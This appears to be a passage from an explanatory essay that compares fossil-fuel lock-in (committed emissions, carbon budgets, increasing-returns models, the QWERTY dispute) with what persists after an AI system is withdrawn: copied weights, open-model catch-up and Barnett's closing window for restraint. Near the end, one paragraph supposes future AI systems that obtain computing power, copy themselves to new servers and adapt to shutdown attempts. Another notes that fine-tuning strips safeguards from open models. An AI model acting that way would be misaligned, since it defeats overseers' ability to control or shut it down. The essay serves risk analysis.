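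In the 2019 study, changing the assumed lifetime of existing equipment by five years changed total committed emissions by roughly 70 to 100 billion tonnes. Changing utilisation by nine percentage points had a similar effect. If power plants and factories last 20 years and run at 20% of capacity, the total drops to 226 billion tonnes, and if they last 60 years at 80%, it rises to 1,479 billion. Tong and colleagues think the low end is probably unrealistic, because owners who ran their plants so little would not recover their investment.

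Use of existing equipment can change quickly and then change back. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall in fossil emissions for the year, to 38.2 billion tonnes, as the Iran conflict cuts oil use. Drivers who drive less because petrol is expensive still own the same cars, so they may later emit much of the CO2 they avoid this year.

### The remaining carbon budget

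Tong and colleagues compared their total with the IPCC's remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C, which was the 420 to 580 billion tonnes of CO2 that people could still emit from the start of 2018. Emissions from existing equipment alone would exceed that budget. Emissions from existing equipment and the proposed plants together would use up about two-thirds of the budget for 2 °C.

Earlier in 2019, C. J. Smith and colleagues had been more hopeful. They estimated that the world would have a 64% chance of staying below 1.5 °C if owners phased out fossil-fuel equipment at the end of its life, starting at once. Their emissions total, 715 billion tonnes, was slightly higher than Tong's. They were more hopeful because their model gave less warming per tonne than the IPCC's budget did, and because their scenario cut methane and other pollutants to zero along with carbon dioxide. Tong and colleagues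 call that a "formidable scenario", and it is hard to see how closing power plants would bring it about, since much of the world's methane comes from farming.

The budget has since become much smaller. In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project, a research network that publishes a yearly account of emissions, put it at 170 billion tonnes for 1.5 °C, counting from January 2026, along with 525 billion for 1.7 °C and 1,055 billion for 2 °C. A year later, the network's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gave 150 billion tonnes for 1.5 °C, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. (People emitted about 43 billion tonnes in 2026, including the effects of deforestation. Subtracting that from 170 leaves less than 130, so the researchers must also have revised their estimate upwards.)

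The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 658 billion tonnes describes the equipment of 2018 and the 150 billion tonnes is the budget of late 2026. But the commitment would have had to shrink by more than three-quarters in eight years to fit the budget, while emissions were rising, so existing equipment is enough to pass 1.5 °C even without an exact update. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) now treats passing that limit by more than 0.1 °C as unavoidable. The 2 °C budget is larger than the commitment from existing equipment, so whether the world passes 2 °C depends mostly on what people build next.

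At the IPCC's best estimate of warming per tonne, the committed 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would add about 0.3 °C of warming, and the range of 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes would add 0.1 to 0.7 °C. UNEP uses nearly the same conversion when it estimates that five more years of emissions at current levels, about 200 billion tonnes, would raise peak warming by around 0.1 °C.

The estimate of future emissions from existing equipment is positive under every assumption about lifetimes, while the zero emissions commitment could be negative. This supports Matthews's view that equipment and habits are the larger source of unavoidable warming, provided that owners' use of their power plants counts as unavoidable.

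### Closing plants early

Davis and Socolow write that "'Committed' does not mean inevitable." An owner can close a plant early, which eliminates its remaining committed emissions. Owners usually retire plants because they cost too much to run or because a replacement is cheaper, and seldom because the plants are worn out.

Among 5,841 generators that had closed since 1971, the median age at closure was 37 years for gas, 35 for oil and 32 for coal. About a quarter of the gas and oil generators closed before they were 20, but only 6% of the coal generators did. These medians probably understate how long plants last, because the sample excludes old generators that are still running. Up to 2012, closures before the age of 40 had removed about 7 billion tonnes from the 629 billion total, while plants that ran beyond 40 had added about 13 billion. On that evidence, 40 years was a reasonable average,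 though it slightly underestimated emissions.

Britain closed its last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, in September 2024. The closure shows that a country can give up coal, as campaigners often point out, but it provides little evidence about early retirement. The plant was more than 55 years old, so commitment accounts count its closure as late.

In 2018 the average coal plant was 11 years old in China and 12 in India, compared with 33 in the European Union and 40 in the United States. China accounted for 41% of all committed emissions. To limit warming to 1.5 °C, power plants would have had to retire after about 25 years, some 15 years ahead of schedule (Bell, 2019, *‘Committed’ CO2 emissions jeopardize international climate goals, UCI-led study finds*). The path with the lowest overshoot in UNEP's 2026 report, on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C, still requires the world to cut coal-fired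 electricity by at least 75% by 2035, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). By then, the average Chinese coal plant of 2018 will be about 28 years old. To follow that path, many owners would have to close plants a decade or more early, or keep them open and hardly run them.

Closing a plant early leaves its owner with a stranded asset, which loses its value before it has paid for itself. Suppose the coal plant in the example above cost $2 billion and loses value evenly over 40 years. At age 15 it is worth $1.25 billion on paper. Closing it then would avoid 108 million tonnes of emissions, so the owner would write off about $12 for each tonne avoided.

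Tong and colleagues valued the world's fossil-fuel-burning equipment at about $22 trillion. Power plants and factories account for only about $5 trillion of that but 519 billion tonnes of the committed emissions, or roughly $10 of equipment per tonne. Vehicles, ships and aircraft account for about two-thirds of the value but less than a tenth of the emissions, or more than $200 per tonne. A government that wanted to avoid emissions at the lowest price by buying out equipment would start with power plants and leave cars until they wore out.

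The cost of $10 a tonne for early retirement covers only the loss on the old equipment. Someone also has to pay for the wind farm or nuclear plant that replaces it, and Tong and colleagues recommend early retirement only where affordable alternatives exist. The loss also falls on particular companies, workers and lenders, who have good reason to resist. Governments can delay retirement too. Scripps News reports that the Trump administration has ordered American coal plants to stay open longer than their owners planned. Extensions like these add relatively little to committed emissions. Davis and Socolow calculated that if every generator in the world that was already past 40 in 2012 had run for five more years, committed emissions would have grown by 7 billion tonnes, or about 2%.

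Cancelling a plant before it is built costs less than closing it afterwards. Studies based on 2016 data estimated that proposed coal plants would emit 150 to 210 billion tonnes of CO2. Two years later, Tong and colleagues found only about 100 billion, largely because companies had cancelled many of the projects. The difference, 50 to 100 billion tonnes, is as much as the world would save by retiring all its existing equipment about five years early.

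## How technologies and institutions kept fossil fuels in place

Committed emissions are the future emissions expected from machines that people already own, so they do not explain why the owner of a worn-out coal plant or petrol car has so often bought another one. The usual explanation is increasing returns, the tendency of a technology to become more attractive as more people adopt it. This explanation does not depend on the chemistry of carbon dioxide, so it is the part of the climate account that could most easily apply to other technologies. But economists disagree about it more than climate scientists disagree about the carbon cycle.

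### Arthur's adoption model

The economist W. Brian Arthur drafted the standard model of lock-in in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, are replacing an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each buys A or B and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person also gains *r* for every earlier buyer of the same technology, for instance because its makers have learned from experience.

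Someone who prefers B will still buy A if

*r* × (A's lead in buyers) > value of the preference for B

If the preference is worth 2 and *r* is 0.1, a lead of 20 buyers for A exactly offsets the preference, and people who prefer B don't mind which they get. When A leads by 21, they buy A, as does everyone after them, whatever their tastes, so the lead only grows. This is lock-in. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a later restatement of the mathematics, calls the threshold a "point of no return".

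Until one technology reaches the threshold, the lead moves up or down by one with each buyer, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. One technology eventually wins, here after 441 buyers on average (21 × 21). Each is equally likely to win at the start, but if luck puts A ahead by 10, its chance rises to 74%. If *r* is 0.2, a lead of 11 is enough and the race lasts 121 buyers on average. The outcome is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on the order in which buyers arrive, so even an observer who knew everyone's tastes exactly could not name the winner in advance.

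Some technologies behave in the opposite way. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites. If *r* is negative for both technologies, buyers turn to whichever is less popular, and A and B each end up with half the market.

Increasing returns can also leave everyone with the worse technology. Suppose all buyers agree that A is worth 10 at the start and B is worth 9, but A gains 0.1 with each buyer and B would gain 0.3. The first person buys A, which makes it slightly better, so the second person buys it too. After 100 buyers A is worth 20, and B is still worth 9 because nobody has bought it. If the same people had bought B, it would now be worth 39, even though each of them chose the better option available at the time. A small subsidy for B won't change the next buyer's choice, because it would have to cover the whole gap of 11, which grows with every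 further sale of A.

In the model, nobody owns technology A or B, nobody looks ahead, and the gains from popularity never run out. Arthur notes that if the gains run out, the two can go on sharing the market. If someone owned B and foresaw its potential, they could sell it at a loss to the first buyers and earn the money back later.

### Unruh's techno-institutional complex

Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, extended this reasoning from single products to whole energy systems. He called such a system a "techno-institutional complex", meaning a large technology together with the public and private organisations that build, finance, regulate and use it. His most detailed example is the American car.

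In 1885 the petrol engine looked like the least promising replacement for the horse, since it was noisier, dirtier and more dangerous than steam or electric power. But petrol was very cheap, because refiners had it left over from making kerosene, and the result of a race in 1895 led the manufacturer Ransom Olds to switch to it. During the 1890s, about 1,900 American firms offered more than 3,200 kinds of petrol car. By the 1920s only a few dozen firms were left, and in 1955 General Motors, Ford and Chrysler had 90% of the American market.

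Arthur thought that steam might have been the better choice if engineers had developed it as thoroughly as gasoline, and cited a 1970 NASA study that found a modern steam car need not be heavier or cost more in fuel. Even if he was right, a steam car also burns fuel, so the accident that favored gasoline probably mattered little to the climate. What people built around the car once the design was settled matters more.

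The surviving manufacturers stopped looking for new designs and refined the one they had. General Motors divided engine development among 22 teams, including one for ignition and another for lubrication. People who have spent a career on ignition have little to offer a company that wants to build electric motors, and the factories are just as specialised.

Engineering standards tied other industries to the same design. Once refiners and carmakers agreed on octane ratings, which measure how well petrol resists igniting too early, each could invest without worrying about what the other would do. A newcomer with a different fuel has to persuade many firms to change at once, because few people will buy a car they can't refuel and few filling stations will install a pump that no car uses.

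Finance mostly went to established firms. Between 1952 and 1995, American companies paid for nearly 90% of their investment out of their own earnings, so profits from petrol cars largely went back into making petrol cars. Banks also favoured established firms because they prefer borrowers with collateral and a record of repaying debt. Inventors of alternatives had to rely on venture capital or government research grants, which cost more or came with stricter conditions.

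Professions and unions grew up around the car as well. The Society of Automotive Engineers was founded in 1905 and the United Auto Workers in 1936. Universities set up departments of highway engineering, and the YMCA ran schools for mechanics. Engineers, autoworkers and mechanics had skills that were worth more as the number of cars grew. Students had good reason to train for existing jobs rather than for a technology that might never create any.

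Governments then joined in by building roads. The American road lobby included the Portland Cement Association, the Rubber Association of America and the National Paving Brick Association. New roads encouraged more driving, drivers paid fuel taxes, and governments spent the taxes on more roads. Officials supported the system rather than any one company. The government kept extending the road network while it sued General Motors for breaking competition law.

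Electricity had a similar cycle. A regulator approved a new power plant, the larger system produced cheaper power, people bought more appliances, and the extra demand justified the next plant. Investors earned only 5 to 10% a year before adjusting for inflation, but regulation removed most of the risk. A regulator who might lose their job over a blackout had a strong reason to approve a familiar type of plant over an untested one.

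Habits came last and may be the hardest to change. People chose homes, jobs and shops assuming they would drive. Germans have long resisted a general speed limit on the autobahn, and the United States dropped its 55-mile-an-hour limit in 1995, although such limits save fuel.

Unruh's account is a narrative without a formal model, and he doesn't estimate how much each link contributes. His evidence that something was holding back cleaner technology is also indirect. Engineers kept finding ways to save both energy and money. In 1980 the British Department of Energy identified cost-effective savings of 20%, and in 1990, after those had been used up, a second study found another 20%. Many economists reply that such savings must have hidden costs, or people would have made them already. Unruh accepts that systematic research had not settled the question. His better evidence is that governments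 were still subsidising fossil fuels by an estimated $200 billion a year in the 1990s, which is hard to explain by the merits of the fuel.

An organisation can also stay locked in to a technology it wants to replace. The US Federal Aviation Administration spent more than $41 billion over nearly two decades trying to replace air traffic control equipment it had installed in the 1950s and 1960s, and was still using the old equipment when Unruh wrote.

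### Three kinds of lock-in and how people escape them

Sixteen years later, Unruh and other researchers reviewed the evidence in *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016), which divides the problem into infrastructural, institutional and behavioural lock-in.

Infrastructural lock-in comes from equipment that people have already paid for. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $60 per megawatt-hour, half for construction and half for fuel and upkeep, and a clean alternative costs $45 in total. Anyone building from scratch will choose the clean plant. But the owner of an existing coal plant can't get the construction money back, so they compare $45 for clean electricity with $30 to keep the coal plant running. If each megawatt-hour from coal releases 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a carbon tax of about $17 a tonne would make the two costs equal. Seto and colleagues report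 higher estimates for real cases. Displacing a coal plant early could take a tax of up to $100 a tonne, and displacing a petrol car could take more than $1,000. Those estimates are over a decade old, and clean technology has become cheaper since.

How hard it is to escape infrastructural lock-in depends on how long the equipment will last, what it costs to abandon, and whether a good alternative exists. Escape is easiest when a plant is due for replacement or when a country has not yet built one. Street layouts are harder to escape than power plants because they can determine for centuries how far people travel.

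Institutional lock-in is usually deliberate. Companies that profit from a set of rules spend some of the profit on keeping those rules in place, and lawmakers design institutions to be stable. Escaping lock-in tends to begin with a shock that briefly makes political change possible, and having a new policy ready helps. After the oil embargoes of the 1970s, France invested heavily in nuclear power, whose share of French electricity rose from 25% in 1980 to 75% in 2012. Britain went through the same shock, but its nuclear share rose only from 12% to 19%.

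Politics that favour fossil fuels can change, as they did in Germany. Support for renewable energy grew after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and a law then created incentives for people to invest in it. The new industry organised and lobbied. Traditional power companies tried to have the policies repealed, and when they failed, investors became more confident and renewables grew faster. Governments can also withdraw support for renewables, as Nevada did after that support had persuaded people to buy solar panels.

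Behavioural lock-in consists of habits and shared norms. A commuter who drives every morning stops comparing the car with the bus, so information campaigns have little effect. In a review of 77 attempts to change how people travel, fewer than a fifth met good research standards, and only half of those reduced car use. Habits are easiest to change when something else disrupts the routine. Among 14,000 residents of Brussels, those who had recently moved house were more likely to apply for energy subsidies than those who had lived in the same home for over three years. In another study, drivers who received a free bus pass for a month were still taking the bus more often a month after it expired, though the longer-term effect is doubtful. Norms can take centuries to change, but attitudes to smoking and family size changed much faster.

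The three kinds of lock-in reinforce one another. Suburbs make people dependent on cars, and car owners vote for roads, so if a city builds a tram line, few people may live near it. Seto and colleagues therefore think that escaping lock-in takes more effort, in more areas, than getting into it did. They add that people settle into a technology within years or decades, while the climate and the oceans respond over centuries, which they think "almost guarantees" that a technology will be everywhere before anyone detects its unforeseen damage to the environment.

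### The dispute over the keyboard

Arthur's claim that a market can settle on the worse technology is controversial, and the argument has centred on typewriters. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the keys of his typewriter, with QWERTY in the top row, so that the typing bars would not jam. Remington built about 1,000 of these machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers copied it. The economic historian Paul David made the story famous in a 1985 article. He argued that typists' skills had to match their machines, that the whole system became cheaper as more people used the same layout, and that typists could not easily unlearn a skill. By the time better machines had solved the jamming problem, it was too late to change the layout.

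QWERTY's rival was August Dvorak's 1932 layout, which early reports described as 35% faster. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page on the layout's advantages, Dvorak estimated that a typist's fingers travelled 12 to 20 miles a day on a QWERTY keyboard and about one mile on his. A 1944 US Navy study seemed to confirm that his layout was better.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined the old typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. The two groups of typists in the Navy study were not comparable. The researchers took the Dvorak group's speed on the first and last days of training but averaged the QWERTY group's speed over the first four days and the last four, which made the QWERTY group's improvement look smaller. Dvorak himself apparently helped supervise the study, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The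 Dvorak keyboard layout*.

*Dvorak keyboard layout* describes a more careful test that Earle Strong ran for the US government in 1956. He retrained QWERTY typists on Dvorak's layout until they regained their old speed, which took 100 hours. He then gave them further training alongside QWERTY typists of equal ability, who practised on their usual layout. The Dvorak group did no better than the QWERTY group.

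Dvorak's supporters reply that Strong was biased and that the two economists distorted the evidence themselves. Strong also had only ten typists in each group, too few to detect a gain of a few per cent. In 2013 the economist Ricard Torres concluded that the Dvorak layout has real advantages. But even *The Dvorak Keyboard* concedes that the Navy experiments were biased at best and possibly fabricated.

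A rough calculation suggests that any advantage of the Dvorak keyboard over QWERTY is small. If retraining takes 100 hours and Dvorak typists are 35% faster, an employer recovers the lost time in under 300 hours of typing. If they are 5% faster, it takes 2,000 hours, or about a year's work. Large offices once employed rooms full of typists and had a strong incentive to seek a 35% gain, yet they did not switch. This is not conclusive, because employers may have been reluctant to pay for training that typists could take to another job. But QWERTY is poor evidence that markets lock people into much worse technologies.

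An example from the energy industry is somewhat stronger. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, came to dominate nuclear power although experts considered other designs superior. The US Navy had adopted light water for its submarines and developed it heavily, so it was far ahead when electricity companies began to buy reactors. The proof is again incomplete, because nobody has built the rival designs in comparable numbers, and if technologies improve with use, as in Arthur's model, nobody can know how good those designs would have become.

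### Costly or inefficient?

Critics of path dependence also make an argument that doesn't depend on who is right about keyboards. People may regret a choice and still be right to stick with it, because switching would cost more than it gained. Sticking with it is inefficient only if the benefits of switching exceed the costs. Critics expect such inefficiency to be rare, because anyone who spots it can usually make money by correcting it.

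If coal did no harm, the owner of the old coal plant that costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run would be right to run it until it wore out, even though everyone would build something else today. But if each tonne of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage, the plant's true running cost is $75, and the $45 replacement is far better for the world. The owner still has no reason to switch, because other people bear the damage. The critics expect markets to correct mistakes because someone can profit by doing so, but that reason doesn't apply here. An employer who retrains typists keeps the extra output, while a power company that avoids a tonne of emissions shares the benefit with eight billion people.

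Fossil fuel dependence is largely an ordinary pollution problem, and a high enough carbon tax would solve much of it. But the first buyers of a clean technology pay for improvements that later buyers enjoy, and a carbon tax does not repay them. Such a tax is also hard to pass. Unruh points out that the costs of climate policy fall on a few well-organised industries while the benefits are spread thinly across everybody, so opposition is much easier to organise than support. Lock-in helps to explain why so few governments have introduced the tax that economists recommend.

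Fossil fuels provided cheap and reliable energy, and for most of their history hardly anyone knew about the warming. Coal was for a long time an efficient choice given what people knew. It became inefficient as evidence of the damage accumulated and the alternatives improved, but by then the roads, refineries, unions and regulators were all in place.

### How clean technology got cheap enough to compete

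The example in which A was worth 20 and B was worth 9 also shows how to escape lock-in. A government could pay each new buyer of B just enough to make up the difference. Each sale would raise B's value by 0.3, so the next buyer would need a smaller subsidy.

| Buyers of B so far | Value of B | Subsidy needed by the next buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
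| 30 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| 37 | 20.1 | 0 |

The government spends about 207 on the first 37 buyers, and after that B sells without help. If it stops after 30 buyers, it has spent nearly 200 and everyone goes back to A. Arthur concluded more generally that small subsidies fail to revive the excluded technology, while large ones swing the market and drive out the former leader. Unruh (2002) also suggested that industrial countries may need a push from outside the system to escape carbon lock-in.

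Government policies, with Germany's among the earliest, have given solar power, batteries and electric cars a push. The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions found that between 2010 and 2019 the unit costs of solar energy and lithium-ion batteries both fell by about 85%, while the use of solar power grew more than tenfold and that of electric cars more than a hundredfold. Solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, after their output doubled in three years, according to the energy think tank Ember. BloombergNEF, a research firm, put the average price of a battery pack at $115 per kilowatt-hour in 2024, down from about $800 in 2013. The International Energy Agency counted more than 17 million electric cars sold in 2024, including plug-in hybrids. They made up over a fifth of new cars sold worldwide and nearly half of those sold in China. In Norway, almost nine in ten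 new cars were fully electric.

The increasing returns that once favoured petrol now favour its competitors. More electric cars justify more charging points, which make the next electric car more attractive, and mechanics and investors follow. *Irreversibilities in climate action* (Wilson, 2025), a set of slides, lists cost parity between renewables and fossil fuels, and price parity between electric and petrol cars in Norway, as obvious examples of irreversible change. "Irreversible" may be too strong, since governments can still tax or obstruct a cheaper product. But bringing the petrol car back in Norway would now take an effort, as selling any other kind of car did fifteen years ago.

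Clean technologies can also lock each other out. Perovskite, a newer material for solar cells, may turn out cheaper and more efficient than silicon. Yet Seto and colleagues noted in 2016 that American agencies gave it little research money compared with silicon, which already dominated the market. Silicon is good enough that a delay in developing perovskite would do modest harm, but the example is a reason for governments to be careful about what they entrench, even when they mean well.

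Chemical companies moved away faster from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer. Once international negotiations had begun, the companies looked for substitutes and found some that were cheaper, and CFC use then fell faster than the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required. The CFC industry was much smaller than the fossil fuel industry and had far less built around it, but its decline shows that an entrenched product can disappear quickly once a cheaper one does the same job.

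### Why the delay still matters

Arthur's model makes lock-in permanent because technology A keeps improving forever and nobody ever has to buy again. Real equipment wears out, so its owners choose again every few decades. Improvement also slows. The efficiency of steam turbines levelled off near 36% long ago, while solar cells and batteries were still improving quickly. New firms with nothing invested in the old design can start in small markets that established companies ignore. Electric light replaced gas light, which had replaced whale oil, and in many places trucks replaced the railways that had replaced canals. Unruh concluded from this history that lock-in "can only delay" the replacement of fossil fuels.

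During the delay, however, carbon dioxide accumulates. Fossil emissions have kept growing even as solar power became cheaper, because total energy demand also grew. Each year of current emissions adds about 0.02 °C of warming, so a twenty-year delay caused by lock-in adds about 0.4 °C. This warming will remain for centuries after the last petrol car is scrapped.

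## What remains after an AI system is withdrawn

An AI harm would match the warming that fossil fuels leave behind only if something harmful remained after people withdrew the system. Several things could plausibly remain. People may hold copies of the weights, and engineers still know how to build a similar model. The text and code the system wrote stay in circulation, and the system may have changed some users' beliefs.

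### Copies of the weights

Once a company has published a model's weights, all it can do is stop distributing them. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can also remove the files, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Removal does not stop anyone who has saved a copy or finds one posted elsewhere.

A developer can't make the owner of a saved copy install a safer version, and the owner can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers also have no central point from which to see how people use, alter or pass on a downloaded model. Some developers hide identifying signals in a model or its output to trace copies, but these signals are harder to maintain when someone else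 controls the software.

Plants and oceans take up about three-fifths of a pulse of carbon dioxide within a century, but no comparable process removes a model's weights. Hard drives fail and people delete files, but one surviving copy is enough to replace all the others. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

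A closed model could spread in the same way if its weights were stolen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, but such models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

Barnett argues that a company ordered by a government to delete a model could obey and still be unable to prove it, even if the model had never left the company. Training spreads many instances of a model across many chips and saves versions along the way, so deletion is harder to verify than the closure of a coal plant, which inspectors can see. Tamper-proof logs would help, but an attacker can sometimes recover weights from the physical behaviour of the hardware, and the developer is better placed to do that than any outsider. Barnett calls verifiable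 deletion an unsolved problem. It matters most between rival countries, each of which would want proof before giving up its own model.

### What an old copy can still do

The biggest difference between carbon dioxide and model weights is that the gas traps heat on its own, while a model does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable hardware and gives it a task. Old models also fall behind new ones, and people learn to defend against what the old ones can do. The harm that copies of the weights can do may therefore fade, even though the copies never go away. Warming from carbon dioxide, by contrast, hardly falls even as the gas slowly leaves the air.

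How comforting that is depends on how much of a barrier the hardware is and how quickly defences improve. The hardware is a weak barrier. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips (GPUs), but a cluster of only a few can run it. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer's GPU match the best AI within a year or less. Running costs are low too. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated break-in to a company network. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the cost of one long attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open one that did not get as far.

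Software defences do improve, because people repair software. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The risk researcher Henry Papadatos replies that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A repair can even help attackers for a while. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users.

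The argument that old models become harmless is much stronger for hacking than for biology, because human bodies can't be given security updates the way software can. A model published today that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen would be nearly as useful to them in ten years, unless vaccines or the screening of DNA orders improved a lot by then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and finds little evidence on how well such protective measures work against AI-related risks.

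It would also fail for a model that could run without people. Barnett describes future systems that could obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. He cites a study by the research organisation RAND that considers responses as drastic as electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet, and he doubts that even these would be sure to work. A dangerous system of this kind would do harm without further human action, as carbon dioxide does.

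### The four-month lag

Withdrawing a closed model achieves little if an open model can soon do whatever it does. Epoch AI has measured how long open models take to catch up, using a capabilities index that combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

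The figure is probably on the low side. It counts an open model as having caught up when its score is statistically hard to tell apart from the leading model's. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading companies sometimes don't release their best models. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

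Government testers got similar results. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. AISI looked only at hacking and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability.

Suppose a company releases a closed model in January and a comparable open one appears in May. If people discover in March that the closed model is doing serious harm, withdrawing it keeps the capability out of general use for two months, which gives defenders time to prepare. By June, withdrawing it would remove only one supplier, since anyone could still download the open model. Withdrawal here restricts access only if the harm is discovered within four months of release, which is very little time. The warming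 from a tonne of carbon dioxide takes about ten years to peak. An AI harm that took even one year to show up would usually appear too late for withdrawal to restrict access.

But the lag exists only because some companies, many of them Chinese, keep publishing their weights. If they stopped, the published models would remain and closed models would pull further ahead. AISI also warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the sharp jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. Past releases therefore set a minimum level of capability available to anyone, but they do not commit anyone to raising it.

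Publishers can defend a release by arguing that it adds little risk if similar models are already available. Risk assessors call this added risk the marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many small increases can compound into a large one even if each looks acceptable. Owners of power plants could make the same defence, since no single plant warms the planet noticeably.

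### Methods that nobody can unpublish

Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a capability takes 10,000 chips to train today, it would take one chip in a little over eight years at the low end of that range, and in a little over two years at the high end. These times are only illustrations, because no such trend can continue forever.

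Knowledge of how to train models more cheaply behaves much like global temperature. The cost of training depends on all past research. If research stopped, that cost would stay roughly the same, apart from any further savings from cheaper chips, and would not go back up. The AI case is worse in one respect, because people could in principle remove carbon dioxide from the air, but nobody knows how to make everyone who has read a published idea forget it. On the other hand, a cheaper method does no harm by itself, and it also makes useful models cheaper.

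### Barnett's list of closing windows

Barnett considers what this means for governments. He uses "the option to restrain AI" to mean that major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. His argument does not depend on whether they want to do so now.

The restrictions Barnett has in mind rely on counting chips. Governments would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and limit research that would make the threshold useless. They would also inspect one another. People could keep using existing models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous. He applies that term to any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build such a model, or be modified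 to do either.

He then lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option, in four groups, and rates how reversible each one is.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware governance failures | Evasion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | |
| Erosion of training thresholds | | Training spread over many small clusters; failure of research restrictions | Continued progress in methods; new kinds of AI and models that improve by running longer |
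| Catastrophically dangerous models | | | Developing one; releasing one; releasing an autonomous one |
| Political feasibility | Influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

AI chips are fairly easy to control for now, because very few factories make them and most of the world's AI computing power sits in a small number of large data centres. Smuggling could change that, as could governments stockpiling chips because they expect a ban. If inspectors stopped trusting the monitoring equipment, states might have to disconnect the chips altogether, which would also end the useful work that existing models do.

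In the second group, training over many small clusters matters because each cluster could be too small for inspectors to monitor. Authorities might then lower the size limit or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Restrictions on research would be easier to enforce while fairly few people can advance the frontier, since governments could track and interview them. AI systems that did the research themselves would make that approach largely ineffective.

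The third group is the only one in which every rating is "almost impossible", mostly because weights are easy to copy and their deletion is hard to verify. In the fourth group, Barnett expects voters and firms that rely on AI to resist restraint. He takes some hope from the START nuclear arms treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. But a war between the United States and China could rule out any agreement for a long time.

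The ratings are Barnett's own judgement rather than measurements, and he does not define the three labels in years or in cost. The labels don't always match his text. He writes that the wide spread of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible", but the table lists it as "difficult". Other experts might reasonably move several entries by a column.

His table of how the pathways interact is perhaps more useful than the ratings, because it shows how a reversible failure can lead to an irreversible one. He thinks eight of the fourteen other pathways could directly cause the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. One of the eight is a state's refusal to accept inspectors. A new government could reverse that refusal in a day, but if such a model had been trained in the meantime, it could not undo the training.

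Barnett describes a closing window for preventing harm. In climate terms, its closing is more like losing the power to shut down coal plants than like the warming itself, and some of these windows could close without anyone being hurt. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and he treats that as a reason to act early. But it also means that nobody can check his claim that the window is closing against a measurement, as a modeller can check a claim about the carbon budget.

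### AI-written code and text

A firm that cancels its AI coding assistant keeps the software the assistant wrote, including any security flaws. Engineers can read and replace the code, so the main obstacle is cost. Replacing software can be expensive, as it was for American air traffic control, but that is also true of software written by people.

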